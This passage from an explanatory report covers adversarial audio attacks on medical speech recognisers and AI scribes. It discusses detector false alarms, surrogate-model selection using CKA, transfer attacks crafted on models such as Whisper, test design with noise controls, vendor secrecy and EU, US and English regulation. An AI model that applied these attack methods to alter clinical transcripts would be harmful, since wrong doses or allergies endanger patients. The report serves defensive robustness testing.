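Restricting the checks to risky actions cuts false alarms twentyfold, but it leaves the other 9,500 recordings unprotected. An allergy left out of a routine letter could still harm someone months later. The hospital also shouldn't rely only on the transcript to decide which recordings are risky, because an attack might remove the words that mark a recording as risky.

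One attack a day is also a pessimistic assumption. At one attack a year, a single detector would raise about 36,500 false alarms for each true alarm, while the strictest combination would raise about 18.

The burden of false alarms depends on who checks them. Suppose 500 clinicians each make 20 recordings a day, and 100 of those 10,000 recordings trigger false alarms. A security team that spends three minutes listening to each one would need five hours a day. If clinicians check their own recordings instead, each gets about one false alarm a week. That is manageable, but people who almost never see a true alarm may start to dismiss alarms without reading them.

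Published detectors also don't reach the assumed rates on every attack. At this hospital, the best version of DistriBlock would raise about 1,500 false alarms a day and miss half of the untargeted attacks. An attacker who had prepared for the detector would lower the 99% detection rate further without changing the number of false alarms.

A hospital can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on its own recordings, but it needs a lot of them. If the detector raises no false alarms on $n$ clean recordings, its true rate is probably below $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). Showing that it wrongly flags fewer than one recording in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean recordings, assuming it flags none of them.

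### Choosing models to attack

A tester who can't see the vendor's model can craft adversarial audio on other models, called surrogates, and send it through the service. The results depend on which surrogates the tester chooses. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose a way to choose them and explain why no choice can cover every attack.

Cox and Bunzel cite earlier work which found that the adversarial examples two models share can fill a continuous region with about 25 dimensions, or 25 independent ways to vary a perturbation. Trying only two values for each dimension would take about 34 million trials for a single input, or more than a year at one query per second. They also cite a proof that a problem in training classifiers on data with outliers is computationally hard. Testing a finished recogniser is a different problem, so the size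 of the search is the better argument that exhaustive testing is impractical.

Since a complete test is impossible, they recommend using some surrogates that resemble the target and some that don't. The similar ones are more likely to share its weaknesses, and the dissimilar ones may reveal weaknesses that the others miss. To measure similarity, they use centred kernel alignment (CKA). The tester gives both models the same inputs and records how their internal layers respond. For each model, the tester then makes a table that shows how alike its responses are for every pair of inputs. If $K$ is the target's table and $L$ the surrogate's, then

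$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\;\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

HSIC measures how strongly two tables vary together, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. A high score means that when the target processes two inputs similarly, the surrogate does too.

Cox and Bunzel suggest using more than two surrogates, preferably at least five, with at least one scoring 0.55 or higher and at least one scoring 0.35 or lower. These thresholds come from convolutional image classifiers, most of which score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other, so testers would have to set new ones for speech recognisers. The paper reports no experiments and doesn't fit the regression it mentions for estimating risk, so it doesn't show that choosing surrogates this way finds more weaknesses than a sensible choice by hand.

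A hospital also can't calculate CKA for a closed product, because the calculation requires the target model's internal responses. The vendor has access to these and could share the scores or run the whole test. Cox and Bunzel hope to replace CKA with a measure based on a model's architecture, but architecture alone would be a poor guide for speech. Targeted audio crafted on wav2vec 2.0 failed on a model with the same architecture but without the same pretraining.

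Without the vendor's help, a hospital can use what is known about the model's origin to choose which models to attack in its tests. If the product might be derived from Whisper, the tester should attack several versions of Whisper. A large HuBERT model, wav2vec 2.0 and one or two of the Nvidia models from ZQ-Attack would add variety, and the tester should also craft some recordings against several models at once. The product's ordinary transcription errors may also give clues to its origin. A product that inserts subtitle credits into silent recordings might be related to Whisper, although this is only a hint, and fine-tuning can remove such errors.

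### Running the test

Scripted consultations are better test material than real ones, because they expose no patient's data and the tester knows what each person said. The script can include similar drug names, doses and negations that occur only once. The test should use the hospital's own voices, accents and microphones, since a product that works well elsewhere can do badly there.

Each attacked recording needs a control. If the attack adds a perturbation to the sound, the control is the same recording with random noise added at the same SNR. Suppose a product gets 20 of 1,000 critical items wrong on clean audio, 25 with noise and 90 under attack. The attack then causes about 65 more errors than equally loud noise. If the product had made 85 errors with noise, the main problem would be poor performance in noise, a different and probably more urgent fault. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in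 *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, make the same distinction between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural changes in the data.

The right control for a resynthesised voice is one resynthesised by the same software without the attack. Using noise as the control wouldn't show whether the resynthesis itself had damaged the speech.

The tester should report the word error rate (WER) and count errors in critical items separately. One wrong dose barely changes the WER of a long consultation, but it is 5% of the critical items in a script that contains 20. Drugs and symptoms that appear in the transcript but were never spoken need their own count, because they aren't among the script's items. The people who score the transcripts shouldn't know which recordings were attacked. The tester should also submit each recording several times, since some services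 return different transcripts for the same audio.

With an AI scribe, the tester should examine both the transcript and the final note. A note may look correct because the language model filled in missing words from context, and it might fill them in wrongly the next time. If the product shows only the note, the hospital needs the vendor's help to find which stage caused an error.

Audio sent through the real service passes through any cleaning step the vendor uses, but that alone doesn't make the test adaptive, because the tester may have crafted the audio without taking that step into account. The vendor should therefore tell an independent tester, in confidence, which base model, training method, filters and detectors it uses. It should also let the tester refine the attack with a limited number of queries, as someone with a trial account could.

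In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that reports of penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a device, describe the testers' independence and expertise and the test's scope, duration, methods and results. It also recommends that manufacturers submit the original report if a third party did the work. A hospital could ask its vendor for the same. Mercolli and colleagues also want vendors to state their threat model, meaning the attacker's assumed goals, knowledge and abilities. For example, a hospital can check the claim "Tested against an attacker with Whisper large-v3, no queries and a perturbation at 27 dB", whereas "Tested against adversarial audio" gives it very little information.

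### What a passed test can't guarantee

If none of 300 attacked recordings produces a critical error, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, by the same rule as for false alarms. Someone who altered 1,000 stored files might succeed with about ten. The 1% applies only to the tested attacks on similar recordings.

A recogniser that does well in a test can still fail against a new kind of attack. Adversarially trained versions of Whisper would have passed a test with ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD), but they still failed against the resynthesised voice.

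A test result may also stop applying when the vendor updates the model. Even when the FDA regulates an AI product as a device, the manufacturer can agree a plan for future changes with the agency in advance and then make them without another submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Hospitals should ask for notice of updates and repeat at least a small version of the test after each one.

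A hospital learns more when the product fails a test than when it passes. If audio crafted on a public model changes doses in the product's transcripts, the product has a real weakness, and the vendor can use the recordings to investigate it.

### How much should the vendor keep secret?

Vendors have some good reasons for secrecy. An attacker who doesn't know the base model may choose the wrong surrogate, and may get only one attempt at a stored dictation file. Against TransferBreaker, attackers who copied the training method did much more damage than those who had only the public base model. Hiding confidence scores also makes query attacks much harder.

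The identity of the base model is hard to keep secret. The vendor may announce it in a blog post, as Nabla did, or a former employee may reveal it. The attacker can also try several candidates. If crafting a recording takes ten minutes per model, covering ten models takes less than two hours. Audio crafted against all ten together may work even if the attacker never identifies the right one.

Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure even if the attacker knows everything except the key. The comparison with speech recognition isn't exact, but it shows the problem with relying on a secret base model. A company can replace a leaked key in minutes, but replacing a base model takes months of training and testing. Secrecy also keeps out people who might find a weakness before an attacker does.

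Mercolli and colleagues note that some researchers want developers to publish code and trained models so that others can test them, but don't expect medical vendors to do so. They ask instead for detailed documentation of robustness and access to the risk assessments behind regulatory approval. The FDA likewise warns that failing to disclose third-party software can hide sources of risk from a device's users. A public base model seems to be a similar dependency, though the FDA doesn't say so in that passage.

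A reasonable vendor would keep the parameters, scores and detector thresholds private, but disclose the base model and the defences to hospitals and independent testers under a confidentiality agreement. The vendor should then judge its product by how well it resists attacks from a tester who has that information, and treat any remaining secrecy as extra protection.

### European Union

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article doesn't mention audio, but this wording covers any kind of input.

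Article 15 doesn't specify a test, a perturbation size or a maximum error rate. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Vendors must state their accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but a reader could be satisfied with a word error rate alone and miss errors in drug names. Nolte and colleagues identified shortcomings in these provisions and wanted to inform the standards and benchmarks that will fill in the details.

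These duties don't yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2027 to products under the laws in Annex I, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed both dates. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists medical devices among the Annex I products.

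The Act treats a medical device that contains AI as high-risk only if an outside body must assess the device before sale. This could include some voice-controlled surgical equipment and some scribes that influence treatment. A plain dictation program that isn't a medical device would normally not be high-risk. Annex III also covers emergency patient triage, so an automated telephone line that ranks urgent calls could face the earlier date.

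### United States

The FDA's nonbinding February 2026 guidance applies to medical devices that contain software, including those that use AI or cloud services, whether or not they connect to a network. Its recommended tests cover robustness, malformed and unexpected inputs, and attempts to break in, but the list doesn't mention adversarial examples or audio attacks. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet to maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity and to have a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found after sale.

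In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends testing whether AI-enabled devices withstand foreseeable changes in their input. Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, reports that the draft's seven examples of AI risks include evasion, another name for attacks with adversarial examples. The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* that the agency now asks manufacturers many more security questions about AI, even for some products that don't connect to the internet.

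Many medical recognisers may fall outside all of this. The Congressional Research Service says the FDA has no authority over software that isn't legally a device, and the law excludes some administrative tools and electronic patient records. It also found no sign, as of June 2026, that the FDA had authorised any device that uses generative AI. AI scribes use generative AI to write notes, so the ones in US hospitals presumably lack that authorisation. The FDA's authority over voice control built into a surgical device is much clearer.

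### England

Under NHS England's guidance on scribes that use generative AI in health and care settings, staff must review and approve the output before anyone acts on it, and the organisation should monitor accuracy with data it collects independently of the manufacturer. A product that only produces an easily checked transcript is probably not a medical device, but one that summarises with generative AI probably is. The guidance doesn't discuss altered audio. Its one example of an attack on AI is malicious instructions hidden in text, though it links to a general description that includes adversarial attacks.

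It does include questions a hospital could use to look for weaknesses. They cover whether the product filters or denoises the audio, whether users can see and correct the transcript, how long the supplier keeps the recordings, and whether the user controls what goes into other systems. A hospital could also ask for the name of the base model and the results of adversarial tests.

The national registry of suppliers doesn't replace these questions, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their evidence is complete, without endorsing any of them. Separate data-protection guidance followed in April 2026. It says that organisations don't need explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's own care but must be open about using one, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

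Khozam thinks the registry could become a way to enforce better security. It would suit adversarial testing because many hospitals use the same few products, so one well-run test could serve all of them. Abtahi and colleagues report that such tests are rarely required by regulators or for clinical validation. For now, a hospital that wants one has to negotiate it in the contract, along with permission to attack the service and notice of every model update.
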